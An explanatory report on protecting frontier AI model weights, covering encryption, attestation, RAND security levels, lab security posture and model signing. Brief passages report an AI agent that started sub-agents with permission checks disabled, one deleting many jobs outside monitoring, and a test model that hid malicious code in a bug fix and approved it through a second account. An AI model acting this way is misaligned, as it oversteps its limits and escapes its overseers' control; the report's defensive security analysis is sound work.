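# Custody of frontier AI model weights: keys, attestation and verified loading

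## What model weights are and what it takes to keep custody of them

The weights of an AI model, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. A large language model starts as a fixed arrangement of arithmetic operations, called its architecture, with initial weights that produce gibberish. Training runs text through the model and repeatedly makes small changes to the weights until the outputs are good. The developer then saves the weights to disk as ordinary files. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites billions of parameters per model, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) gives a range from hundreds of billions to a few trillion for the largest models.

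Custody of the weights means control over every copy of those files, with records of who held each copy and what they did with it. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell answers from their best models but keep the files to themselves, and those files are what a rival, a criminal or a foreign intelligence service would most like to have. In December 2026 the Financial Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI systems vulnerable to Chinese state hackers* reported on reviews that found the labs' protection against such theft insufficient. The tools of custody mostly come from cryptography, key management and cloud computing, but they have to protect something peculiar to AI, a very large file that hundreds of machines must read in full all day.

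### Why a copied file is enough

To run a model, a computer turns the user's text into numbers and multiplies them by the weights, layer after layer. The developer plays no part in this calculation. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, lists only two things that a thief needs besides the file. One is computing power, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). The other is the architecture, which a thief might infer from the structure of the weights. The thief avoids the cost of training, reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and doesn't have to collect the data or do the research.

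The thief also escapes the developer's supervision, because filters, usage monitoring and account bans all run on the developer's servers. The stolen model is still trained to refuse harmful requests, but further training can remove this behavior, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that this is much easier with access to the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that an adversary could strip the safeguards and redistribute an unconstrained version at scale.

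A developer can cancel a stolen password but not a stolen copy of a model's weights. Most of the evidence comes from models that developers published on purpose, but the mechanics are the same for a stolen one. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual users, but the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, points out that anyone who has already downloaded it can pass it on by other means. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a peer-to-peer network with no central host that could take it down. RAND counts at least one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time, citing a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

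So custody is almost entirely about prevention, and it makes sense only for weights the developer has not published. It also leaves much unprotected. The architecture, for example, contains far less information than the weights, and an engineer can memorize it and leave with it.

A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, has 10<sup>12</sup> bytes of weights, or one terabyte (1 TB). This agrees with RAND's estimate that frontier models reach terabytes. This report calls it the example model. Its weights fit on one consumer solid-state drive but not on one graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip that runs large models. Nvidia's H100 GPU has 80 GB of memory, so the weights alone fill 13 of them. An amateur with a stolen copy would have some trouble using it, but a company or a government could rent the machines the same day.

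### From first checkpoint to retirement

A model is always more than one file. The table lists where the example model's weights exist in plaintext, meaning readable form, at each stage of its life unless the developer takes special measures.

| Stage | What the developer stores | Where the plaintext is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | A series of checkpoints, about 12 TB each | Memory of the training cluster; checkpoint storage |
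| Evaluation | A finished checkpoint, 2 TB at two bytes per parameter | Memory and disks of the test machines |
| Fine-tuning | A new checkpoint for each variant | Same places as in training |
| Compression | 1 TB at one byte per parameter, 0.5 TB at half a byte | The machine that converts the file |
| Serving | One stored file, loaded onto many groups of GPUs | GPU memory, and host memory on the way there |
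| Delivery to partners | A further copy at each partner | The partner's serving machines; its disks too, if the file arrives unencrypted |
| Retirement | Archives and backups | Every readable copy that nobody deleted |

A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during or after training. Developers save checkpoints at intervals so that they don't lose weeks of work in a crash. These files are large because resuming a run requires more than the weights. Adam, a common training method, keeps two running averages for every parameter, so a checkpoint stores three four-byte numbers, or 12 bytes, per parameter. A thief needs only the weights, which are a third of that data. Checkpoints from late in a run contain models nearly as good as the final one, so a developer may have dozens of valuable copies that nobody in the company thinks of as the product.

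*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) treats training as the safer period because parameters change constantly and stay inside a few tightly managed clusters, whereas the finished model sits unchanged for long periods on machines that other companies own. This reasoning holds for parameters in memory but applies less well to storage, where a checkpoint is a stable file from the moment it is written. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that unless the last steps of training happen inside protected hardware, the weights exist unencrypted before anyone prepares them for deployment. They suggest that the developer either harden the training servers, encrypt the result and destroy the plaintext at once, or train inside protected hardware so that even its own staff never have the weights in readable form.

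A model can be evaluated without making more copies of its weights. Testers who only send prompts and read answers do not need the weights file, and RAND argues that most uses of weights inside a company do not require free read access either. Researchers who study a model's internal workings are a harder case, because they want to look at the weights themselves.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specific body of data. It produces either a complete new set of weights or an adapter, a small file of changes that does little without the original weights. It often takes place on rented infrastructure. Fireworks AI, a US company that runs and customizes models for more than 10,000 customers, was breached twice in October 2026. In the second breach, the intruder entered through a third-party cloud provider and reached Fireworks' development machines (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks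 says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* relays a Bloomberg report that the attackers in the first breach accessed partially created models in some cases. It is unclear from this second-hand account whose models they were or how complete they were, but it is still a reason to protect unfinished models as well as finished ones.

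Quantization compresses a model by storing each parameter in fewer bits, so that the model runs on fewer chips. Users may barely notice a difference in quality, but for record-keeping the compressed model is a different file, and the larger original still exists.

Serving a model creates many copies of its weights. Software reads the weights from storage into the server's main memory and then into GPU memory, where, as Jain and colleagues describe, they stay for as long as the service runs. If the developer of the example model serves it from 100 groups of 13 GPUs, the memory of those 1,300 chips holds 100 TB of weights. The weights cannot simply stay encrypted at this stage, because the multiplication needs their actual values. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that homomorphic encryption, a family of methods for calculating on encrypted numbers, is still too slow for models of this size.

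The weights' exposure inside the GPU depends on the chip. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of the H100, found that code and data must end up as plaintext in the chip's memory even when its protective features are on. Published accounts conflict about Blackwell, the next generation. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the B100, a Blackwell chip, has encrypted memory, while Jain and colleagues describe the memory of both generations as access-controlled but unencrypted.

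Delivery puts copies of the weights on hardware that the developer does not own, at large cloud providers, in smaller data centres close to users, and sometimes on a customer's own premises. Retirement should reduce the number of copies, but switching off the service removes the weights only from GPU memory. Archived copies remain, and one insecure backup can expose the weights however well the other copies are protected. If every remaining copy is encrypted, the developer can make them all useless by destroying the key. This does not work for any copy that somebody once saved unencrypted, which is a good reason to keep few copies from the start. Centralizing copies on a few monitored systems was the first measure listed in RAND's 2024 announcement of its study.

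### The tools

A **digest** is a short value computed from a file. SHA-256, the usual method, produces a 32-byte digest from a file of any size. Changing one bit anywhere in the example model's terabyte gives a completely different digest, so two people can confirm that they hold the same file by comparing digests over the telephone.

Computing that digest requires reading the whole terabyte, even when a machine loads only part of it. A **Merkle tree** lets the machine check each part separately. To build one, a program splits the file into a million one-megabyte blocks and computes a digest of each. It then combines the digests in pairs, computes a digest of each pair, and repeats until one value is left, after 20 rounds. This value, the root hash, depends on every block. A machine that knows the root hash can check a single block using 20 other digests, which total 640 bytes.

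A **digital signature** shows where a file came from, which neither device can do because anyone can compute a digest. The developer publishes a public key, keeps the matching private key, and uses the private key to sign a list of approved digests. A partner who receives the list checks the signature with the public key. Someone who adds a digest to the list cannot produce a matching signature without the private key.

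**Encryption** scrambles the file under a key. The example model becomes a terabyte of unreadable data, which a 32-byte key can restore. The developer can then keep the encrypted file in ordinary cloud storage and concentrate on protecting the key, which is much easier to guard than a terabyte but also much easier to steal in one go. A **hardware security module (HSM)** is a tamper-resistant device that uses keys without revealing them. A server might store the model's key only in encrypted form and send it to the HSM to be decrypted with a master key that never leaves the device, so a thief who takes the server's disk gets nothing usable.

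The weights must still be readable while the model is running. A **trusted execution environment (TEE)** is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its memory from whoever operates the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a current arrangement in which the processor encrypts the program's memory under keys that the host's software never has, the hardware detects tampering, and the links to the GPU and between GPUs carry only encrypted data. A cloud provider's administrator who copies the program's memory gets ciphertext.

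However, this protection only guards against threats from outside the environment. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) reports that an attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running models, and gained the ability to run code on one of NEAR AI's servers. The attacker could have seen users' requests as they were processed, including those in the company's confidential mode. NEAR AI said that confidential computing does not protect against a vulnerability in the software inside the environment. The report is about users' data and doesn't mention stolen weights, but code running in that position also runs where the weights are decrypted.

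**Attestation** lets someone check remotely what software a machine is running. The hardware computes digests, called measurements, of the software it has started, and signs them. If a partner's server starts with an altered loading program, its measurements differ from the expected ones, and the developer's key service can refuse to send the key. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* uses the word more loosely, applying it to assurances about a model's fairness and performance, which no processor can certify.

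### Secrecy, integrity and authorization

Custody of model weights has three aims. Secrecy means nobody else reads the weights. Integrity means nobody has changed them. Authorization means whoever has the right to approve a particular use of them has done so. A developer can achieve any two of these aims and miss the third, so it is imprecise to call weights "secure" without saying which aims have been met.

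Most published work is about secrecy. RAND limited its study to the theft, copying and mimicry of weights and treated integrity as important but out of scope, so its security levels measure resistance to theft. Encryption, HSMs and TEEs are the main protections for secrecy. Digests don't protect it, because a stolen copy of the example model has the same digest as the original.

An insider can compromise the integrity of the weights without stealing them, for example by swapping the approved file for a version with a hidden behaviour trained into it. Digests and signatures reveal the swap if someone checks them when the machine loads the weights. Encryption alone may not reveal tampering, because under some methods an attacker who cannot read the file can still flip chosen bits in the encrypted file, which flips the same bits in the plaintext. Authenticated encryption lets the key holder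 detect such changes by adding a check value that only someone with the key can compute.

Cryptography does less to settle authorization than the other aims, because authorization depends on a decision that people have to make and record. Suppose the developer withdraws a version of the example model after finding that its safeguards are weak, but a partner keeps running it. The file is still secret and unaltered, and the developer's signature is still genuine. Only a key service that checks a current list of approved versions would stop the partner from loading that version again.

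Fortune (2026), drawing on Bloomberg, reported that a few people in a private Discord chat gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the day it was announced. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used leaked knowledge of the company's past practice to guess where the model was hosted. Better encryption of the stored weights would not prevent this kind of intrusion, because a serving machine has already decrypted them and will use them for any request it accepts. Preventing it requires controlling the accounts and permissions around the machine.

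## Choosing a level of protection, and where developers stand

A developer can't defend its weights against everyone, so it has to decide whom it means to stop. Stopping a hobbyist who tries leaked passwords takes much less protection than stopping a foreign intelligence service, and the measures that might stop the intelligence service can also slow down the developer's own researchers. Most discussion of this choice uses the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, from RAND's 2024 report.

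### How RAND built the scale

RAND sorted attackers into five classes by resources and capabilities, with each class able to do everything the weaker classes can. It then defined each security level by the class of attacker that a system at that level can probably stop. The security measures are also cumulative, so a system at SL3 must have everything on the lists for SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures for weights |
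| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access control, access logs, encryption on a best-effort basis |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, keys in a key management system, logs of all sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Centrally managed storage, approval by several people, software interfaces that make copying hard |
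| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A network with no outside connections (from a draft standard of 2026, described below) |

RAND next listed 38 ways of getting at a model's weights, in nine categories, ranging from password guessing and bribery to armed break-ins and military takeover. One is through an additional, less secure copy of the data. RAND included an attack if it found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought the attack was likely to appear soon, or if several experts testified to cases that never became public.

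RAND scored the feasibility of each attack for each class of attacker from 1 to 5. The score is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 defences. Success means getting closer to the weights, which is much easier than stealing them, so the scores are not odds of theft. An attacker who keeps trying also has a better chance than the score suggests. If each attempt had a 20% chance of success (an invented figure), five independent attempts would have a 67% chance of at least one success.

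The scores rest on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies and most of the others from national security agencies and the security industry. The experts gave estimates, commented on RAND's tentative scores, and argued about them in workshops. Most commented on fewer than half of the attacks. RAND describes the results as a "center of mass" of opinion, not a calculated average. It rejected any claim that an attack was infeasible for attackers who had already carried it out.

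RAND used the scores to help decide which measures belong to which level. A defence against a particular attack goes into the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that attack. Eight attacks score 1 for the three weakest classes of attacker and higher for at least one of the two strongest, so defences against them are unnecessary below SL4. RAND then adjusted the lists with its experts, for example to add overlapping layers of defence.

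The evidence is better for the lower half of the scale. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about state attackers, side channels (reading secrets from a machine's emissions or timing), and who has large stocks of zero-days (software flaws the vendor doesn't yet know about). Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of top-level state operations they knew of had never become public, and RAND concluded that its estimates could well be too low.

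The scores also date from 2024, before AI models became good at hacking. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document, recounts a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026. The institute gave several models internet access, turned off some safeguards, and ran one challenge 122 times. In ten runs, a model took action against real targets on the internet. In the most serious case, a model hid malicious code inside a genuine bug fix for an open-source project and used a second account to approve the change. RAND's classes are based on the assumption that attackers with this sort of skill also have money and staff. If anyone can rent the skill, the classes differ less, although attacking an open-source project is much easier than attacking a defended laboratory.

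### From levels to lists of controls

RAND said that its 2024 lists were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Two documents from 2026 go further, and both build on SP 800-53, a widely used catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published on 25 August 2026, adapts 262 controls from the catalogue to address 31 attacks that RAND considers highly feasible. The original list had 38 attacks, and excluding the eight reserved for strong states leaves 30, which is close to the new count. RAND designed the controls so that a developer can add them in steps within six to 12 months. The framework is meant to protect against organized cybercrime and insiders, not state attackers, even if a developer implements all 262 controls.

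At the other end of the scale, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a preliminary draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in 2025 that includes security engineers from the AI laboratories. The group wants SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, and wants developers to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. It assumes an attacker equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion.

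The draft specifies a network with no outside connection. Within it, only machines in "weight enclaves", groups that are isolated even further, may read the weights. Each enclave sits in a single facility and runs only code that the developer has tested and signed. The buildings follow the US government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence secrets, including shielding against radio emissions. Staff fall into five tiers of vetting. Only those in the top tier may enter the most sensitive areas without an escort, and even they must go in with a second person. The draft also limits how fast data can leave an enclave and sets requirements for the AI chips.

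An online copy of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), updated in June, lists 43 controls, compared with 262 for SL3. The list is shorter because Thiergart and colleagues include only what differs from existing high-security baselines, and in this version only what takes years to prepare, such as buildings, hardware and trained staff. SL5 is not less demanding than SL3. They leave the mapping to the baselines for later versions, along with measures against an AI model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out. They also don't know whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in training data, or whether long-distance links between sites can be secured against a state.

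Neither document covers SL4, the level meant to withstand the standard operations of state hackers, so a developer aiming for that level still has to work from RAND's 2024 list.

NIST is writing its own adaptations of the catalogue, which it calls overlays. Its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists model weights among the components to protect and describes five planned overlays, one of them for AI developers. As of 20 October 2026, the page offered a concept paper from August 2025 and an annotated outline from January 2026, but no finished overlay. The outline covers using and fine-tuning predictive AI, so it isn't much help to a company guarding a large language model. The most visible change in October was the name, because an executive order had directed agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

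### Where the laboratories are

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, citing two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the report, and neither company immediately responded to its questions, according to Daily Sabah. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" (Free Press Journal, 2026). *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, also puts frontier companies at roughly SL3.

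These accounts agree on the rough position, which is probably about right. They are much less useful for identifying the gaps, because neither news account lists the missing controls. A level requires every control on its list, so "just below" could mean that one control is missing or that many are.

The field is also small. Someone who worked at Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, co-wrote RAND's 2024 report. Irregular sells security assessments to AI laboratories, and its staff also co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*, which discloses that the company could profit if the paper's recommendations for audits and red-teaming were adopted. The SL5 draft thanks OpenAI's chief information security officer and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. Because of these ties, several sources giving the same level are less independent than they look. The ties don't make the assessments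 wrong, and people with the right knowledge would be hard to find elsewhere.

Anthropic has published more than most developers about its security target. Its policy uses AI Safety Levels, one of which, ASL-3, is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3 describes security measures that protect weights against non-state attackers. The policy text, as quoted in the forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, commits Anthropic to protection against criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate espionage teams and employees. It also covers state programs, but only where they use broad, untargeted techniques.

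Also in May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to narrow this promise. The amendment extended the policy's exclusion from "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" to all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state has compromised them. RAND's SL3 covers insider threats without any such exception. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3, which would fit what the Financial Times reported.

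*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* kept this position. Anthropic put sophisticated insiders out of scope, along with state attackers who use new chains of zero-days, and said that no frontier developer, itself included, could stop them. It listed ten controls, including two-party approval for access to weights, hardware security keys, hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts, a rule that only approved programs can run, and limits on outgoing data. It attached caveats to six of the controls, but the public version of the report redacts the caveats and doesn't show which controls they apply to.

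A single security level is a poor summary of a company's security, because a developer can have some version of an SL4 measure while still lacking something from SL3. Limits on outgoing data are one such measure. They first appear in RAND's 2024 lists at SL4, in a form enforced by hardware.

A developer's level of protection also depends on other companies. The forum post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that a developer's weights are at most as safe as the cloud providers that host them. It argues that if Anthropic's commitments cover corporate espionage teams, they also cover such teams at the hosting companies, and that Anthropic seems unlikely to withstand people who control the machines its models run on. The post offers no evidence of a theft and concedes some ambiguity in the commitment, but its argument about hosting applies to every developer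 that rents its machines. RAND asks developers to protect weights in five settings (training, research, internal use, public service and customers' premises), and a thief needs to breach only the least secure one.

The risk report also describes a record-keeping failure, which matters here because SL3 calls for continuous monitoring. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the sub-agents, so Anthropic learned of the sub-agents from the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no record to confirm this. New controls would very likely have blocked the permission bypass, but offline monitoring still does not cover all staff or all usage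 on sensitive clusters.

Publicly known thefts of weights are rare, and RAND counts only the Meta and Mistral leaks. The recent intrusions at Anthropic let outsiders use a model but did not give them its weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key that worked for about two weeks on models including Mythos Preview. Anthropic said they reached no weights. The rarity of known thefts is some reassurance about criminals, who would probably sell or publish what they stole, but very little about intelligence services, which would do neither. RAND notes that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years.

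### Why a developer might aim higher, and what it would cost

The argument for higher levels of protection depends on what the model can do. A stolen chatbot of 2024 was worth roughly what it cost to train, and by the figures RAND cites, a state with $1 billion to spend could have paid for GPT-4's training more than ten times over. An operation on the SL5 scale makes sense only for stealing a model that money can't quickly replace. Thiergart and colleagues have in mind a laboratory that is close to automating AI research. Its best model would speed up work on the next one, and would give the same help to a state that stole it.

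According to the blogger's summary, Anthropic's risk report gives three reasons why protection gets harder even if a developer does nothing wrong. Developers keep adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies. AI models improve faster than defences do. And theft becomes more attractive whenever a developer closes a legitimate route to a model's abilities, for example by checking customers more carefully or making it harder to train a copy on the model's answers.

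Anthropic seems to accept much of this argument, at least as advice. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) opens with recommendations for the whole industry, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that they name RAND's SL4, a level aimed at state attackers. Anthropic's own risk report, however, puts the more sophisticated of those attackers out of scope.

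The main objection is that strong protection would hinder research. Rosen's list of steps companies would have to take includes cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers, and restricting what employees can reach. The Free Press Journal adds that these steps could slow the development of models. Researchers can now download a software package and start an experiment with it right away, but inside one of the SL5 draft's enclaves they would have to wait for someone to test and sign it. The draft limits this delay by moving experiments outside the enclaves if they don't need direct access to the weights.

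Training across several sites would suffer more. The SL5 draft requires any transfer between enclaves above the data limit to travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues admit that this may make distributed training infeasible, and they suggest a speculative alternative, a form of reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates once a day. A full update for the example model is about 2 TB, which fits on a portable drive, but carrying it between sites would be too slow for standard training, which exchanges updates after every step and runs many steps a day.

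A developer also can't sell access to a model that is kept only on an isolated network. The SL5 draft covers development, training and internal use. To offer the same model to paying customers, a developer has to keep a copy on machines that the public can reach, and that copy would fall outside the protection. SL5 as drafted therefore suits models that a laboratory keeps for itself, and the SL5 draft expects such models to become more valuable than the ones on sale.

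A developer can't put off the whole decision until a model turns out to be dangerous. RAND estimates that reaching SL3 takes up to a year. Chip makers need years to develop hardware security features, and Thiergart and colleagues warn that a customer who arrives late has no influence over the design. They propose paying early for the parts that take longest, which keeps SL5 possible without committing the developer to work under its restrictions now. This seems sensible for a company that expects to have a dangerous model by 2028, but a company that doesn't would be spending heavily on buildings and chips it may never need.

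Governments may also be responsible for some of the cost. *AI Security Priorities* ranks a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage by other states as the top priority, with confidential computing fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights eighth. This order makes sense if, as the paper argues, no company can deal with a hostile state alone.

### Who sets the target

Anthropic wrote the commitment, narrowed it, and now reports on its own compliance. Competitors have little reason to be stricter, since stricter security slows them down and the public bears much of the harm from a theft. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories should "be required to do a lot more".

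In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a 2025 study for RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues examined seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and drew up four options for AI.

| Option | Protection | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security standards enforced by the government | High | High | High |
| Authorization for developers that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
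| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are the authors' judgements. The middle options are weak because a developer can avoid federal authorization by not selling to the government, and can leave an industry scheme whenever it likes. Whoever writes the rules therefore has to keep them mild enough that companies stay. Only standards backed by an act of Congress could address attacks by states and apply to every developer of high-risk models. Under this option, inspectors would visit developers, the government would run its own test intrusions, and a regulator could suspend a company's operations.

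Mitch and colleagues say the choice depends on how dangerous one expects the models to become. If a stolen model could cause a catastrophe, strict rules may be justified. If the expected harm is less severe, a voluntary scheme may be enough. Even the voluntary option includes things that a company can't buy, such as access to government penetration testers and personnel vetting. Companies may need that vetting to reach SL5, because Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether any private company can check its own staff well enough for that level.

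## Identifying each model and recording where it came from

A developer that has chosen a security level still has to know which files the level applies to. By the time the example model goes on sale, its developer may have dozens of training checkpoints, several fine-tuned variants and a compressed version of each, spread across clusters and cloud accounts. The developer needs a register of every set of weights and every copy, and lineage records that connect each model to the one it came from.

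### A register of weights

The standards described below cover signatures and file formats, and leave the register itself to each developer. A workable procedure has five steps:

1. The job that saves a set of weights computes a digest of each file, and a root hash over all of them, as it writes them.
2. The same job creates the register entry, adds its own run number and signs the entry.
3. A named person approves the entry before anyone serves the model or sends it to a partner.
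4. Whoever copies, moves or deletes the weights adds the event to the entry.
5. Any job that changes the files, for example by fine-tuning or compression, creates a new entry with the old root hash as its parent.

The example model's entry might look like this:

| Field | Content | Mistake it guards against |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | Root hash, plus a digest for each file | Confusing two models with the same name |
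| Format and size | SafeTensors (a common format for weights), 10<sup>12</sup> bytes | Missing a conversion or a truncated copy |
| Parent | Root hash of the last training checkpoint | Losing track of derived models |
| Training run | Run number, code version, digest of the data list | Being unable to trace bad data |
| Approver | Name, date, approved use | Serving a model nobody approved |
| Copies | Location, date and key of each copy | Forgetting a backup |

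*Model Weight Registry*, a short technical post, recommends recording the format and size. It also proposes a limits field stating that the entry identifies bytes and does not guarantee anything about safety, licensing or behaviour.

Even the base model has a parent, the last training checkpoint. Stripping that 12 TB file down to the weights and rounding each weight to one byte produces a new file with a new digest.

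The digests should cover the plaintext weights. Encrypting one file under two keys gives two unrelated digests, so a register that used digests of encrypted copies would list one model as two. The entry can also hold the digest of each encrypted copy, so that storage staff who can't decrypt a copy can still check it.

A digest can only help detect changes made to a file after the digest was computed. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by an industry group, recommends signing a model as early as possible, since an insider could alter it between the end of training and its release, and signing it again at publication. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from a group that sets standards for the origin of digital media, recommends a separate record for every intermediate checkpoint, but allows a developer to skip those it will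 never use for a release. That exemption doesn't suit custody well, because a thief can use a late checkpoint even if the developer never meant to release it.

The register is also valuable to thieves because it lists where copies of the weights are held. The group that gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model had to guess where the company hosted it, and a list of copies would have given them the location. The developer should therefore keep the locations separate from the rest of each entry, so that a partner can check a digest without seeing where the copies are.

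### Why a name is not an identity

Someone can reassign a model's name or version tag to a different file. Suppose the developer's servers load whatever model has the tag "production", and on Tuesday an engineer moves the tag to a new file. The logs for Monday and Wednesday then show the same name for two different models, and anyone investigating a bad answer from Monday may test the wrong one.

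The model-sharing site Hugging Face lets users request a specific revision instead of a tag that can later point to a different one. This helps, but a revision can contain many files, so the register still needs the path and digest of the file the machine loaded. Identifying models gets harder as versions multiply. C2PA notes that several releases of a large model are often in use at once, and that without structured records nobody can trace which release came from which.

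A digest has the opposite problem, because it can change even when the model's behavior doesn't. Converting the weights to another file format or adding a line to the file's header changes the digest, though the model still gives the same answers. A model therefore needs both a name that people can use to refer to it and a digest that software can check before loading it.

### Signing the whole model

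An intruder who can edit the register can replace a digest, so the list of digests needs a signature. The main format for signing it is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes OMS as a format for models of any type and size.

A model normally comes as several files, including the weights, a configuration file that describes the architecture, and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The signing program computes a digest of each file and lists it next to the file's path. It puts this list, called a manifest, into a standard order and signs it once. It saves the result as a small separate file, so signing doesn't alter the model. To verify the model, another program checks the signature, computes the digests again and compares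 them with the manifest. The signing program can hash parts of very large files in parallel.

The single signature over the whole set of files prevents a mix of files from different versions from passing verification. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that with separate signatures, users could combine an old configuration file with new weights, and every check would still pass. In Red Hat's demonstration with a small IBM model, deleting the configuration file makes verification fail, although every remaining file is intact.

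### Choosing the signing key

OMS lets the signer choose the kind of key. A company that already runs its own certificate authority to vouch for its keys can use that authority. It can also keep the signing key in an HSM, because Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the software most signers use, supports the standard interface to HSMs. The weakness is that the key is long-lived, so a thief who gains the use of it can sign altered models until somebody notices.

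A self-signed certificate is free, but anyone can make one in any name, so the recipient has to get the genuine certificate through a trustworthy channel. This is practical between two teams in the same company but much less so between strangers.

Sigstore, an open-source project, avoids long-lived keys. Its *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how this works for a model. The training job proves its identity through an account or a cloud platform. Sigstore then issues a certificate that stays valid just long enough to sign one model, and records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit. The log entry lets people verify the model years later, after the certificate has expired.

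The log also helps against insiders. An employee who signs a doctored model in the company's name leaves an entry in it, though the company will notice only if somebody there is monitoring the log. Even with Sigstore, the company has to protect the account and the training job, because whoever takes over either one can sign as the company.

Public logging is awkward for a secret model because competitors can see that the developer signed something and when. The software also works with a private Sigstore installation, which hides the entries but requires outsiders to trust the developer to run its log honestly. For unreleased weights, a private log or a developer-held key in an HSM seems better.

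NVIDIA has signed every model published in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. To check a model, a user downloads it with its signature and NVIDIA's public certificate, then runs the checking program. NVIDIA signs just before publication, so the signature doesn't protect against changes made between training and signing. The certificate also comes from the same service as the model, so an attacker who controlled the service could replace all three files, though a user who had saved the certificate earlier would detect the change.

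The catalogue also shows how easily people can misread a signature. NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with a page for Llama 3.1, a model made by Meta. The signature shows that NVIDIA published those files. The page also names Meta, but it includes no signature from Meta.

IBM signs all the Granite 4.0 checkpoints it publishes on Hugging Face. IBM's *Signature verification* page calls the feature experimental and warns of breaking changes, and Sigstore labels version 1.1.1 of the software "alpha". NVIDIA and IBM both sign models they distribute. A closed developer could use the same format for weights it keeps, but these two cases are not evidence that any closed developer does.

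### Recording the lineage

An OMS signature identifies a model's files, and a lineage record describes how they were made. The general form of a lineage claim, according to the Coalition for Secure AI, is that a model was made by process P with inputs I, "as attested by identity A". The reader therefore has to decide whether to believe A. Software engineers call such a record an attestation, but chip makers use the same word for signed evidence about a machine, so "signed statement" is clearer here.

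Two connected standards for ordinary software provide most of what is needed. In-toto defines the format of a signed statement, which contains a digest of the thing described, a statement type and the content. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines the content for one statement type, the record of how a file was built. An OMS signature is also an in-toto statement, so the same tools can handle OMS signatures and SLSA records. A separate Sigstore project generates SLSA records for models, but only for jobs on GitHub Actions or Google Cloud Platform. A developer that trains on its own cluster would have to write its own generator.

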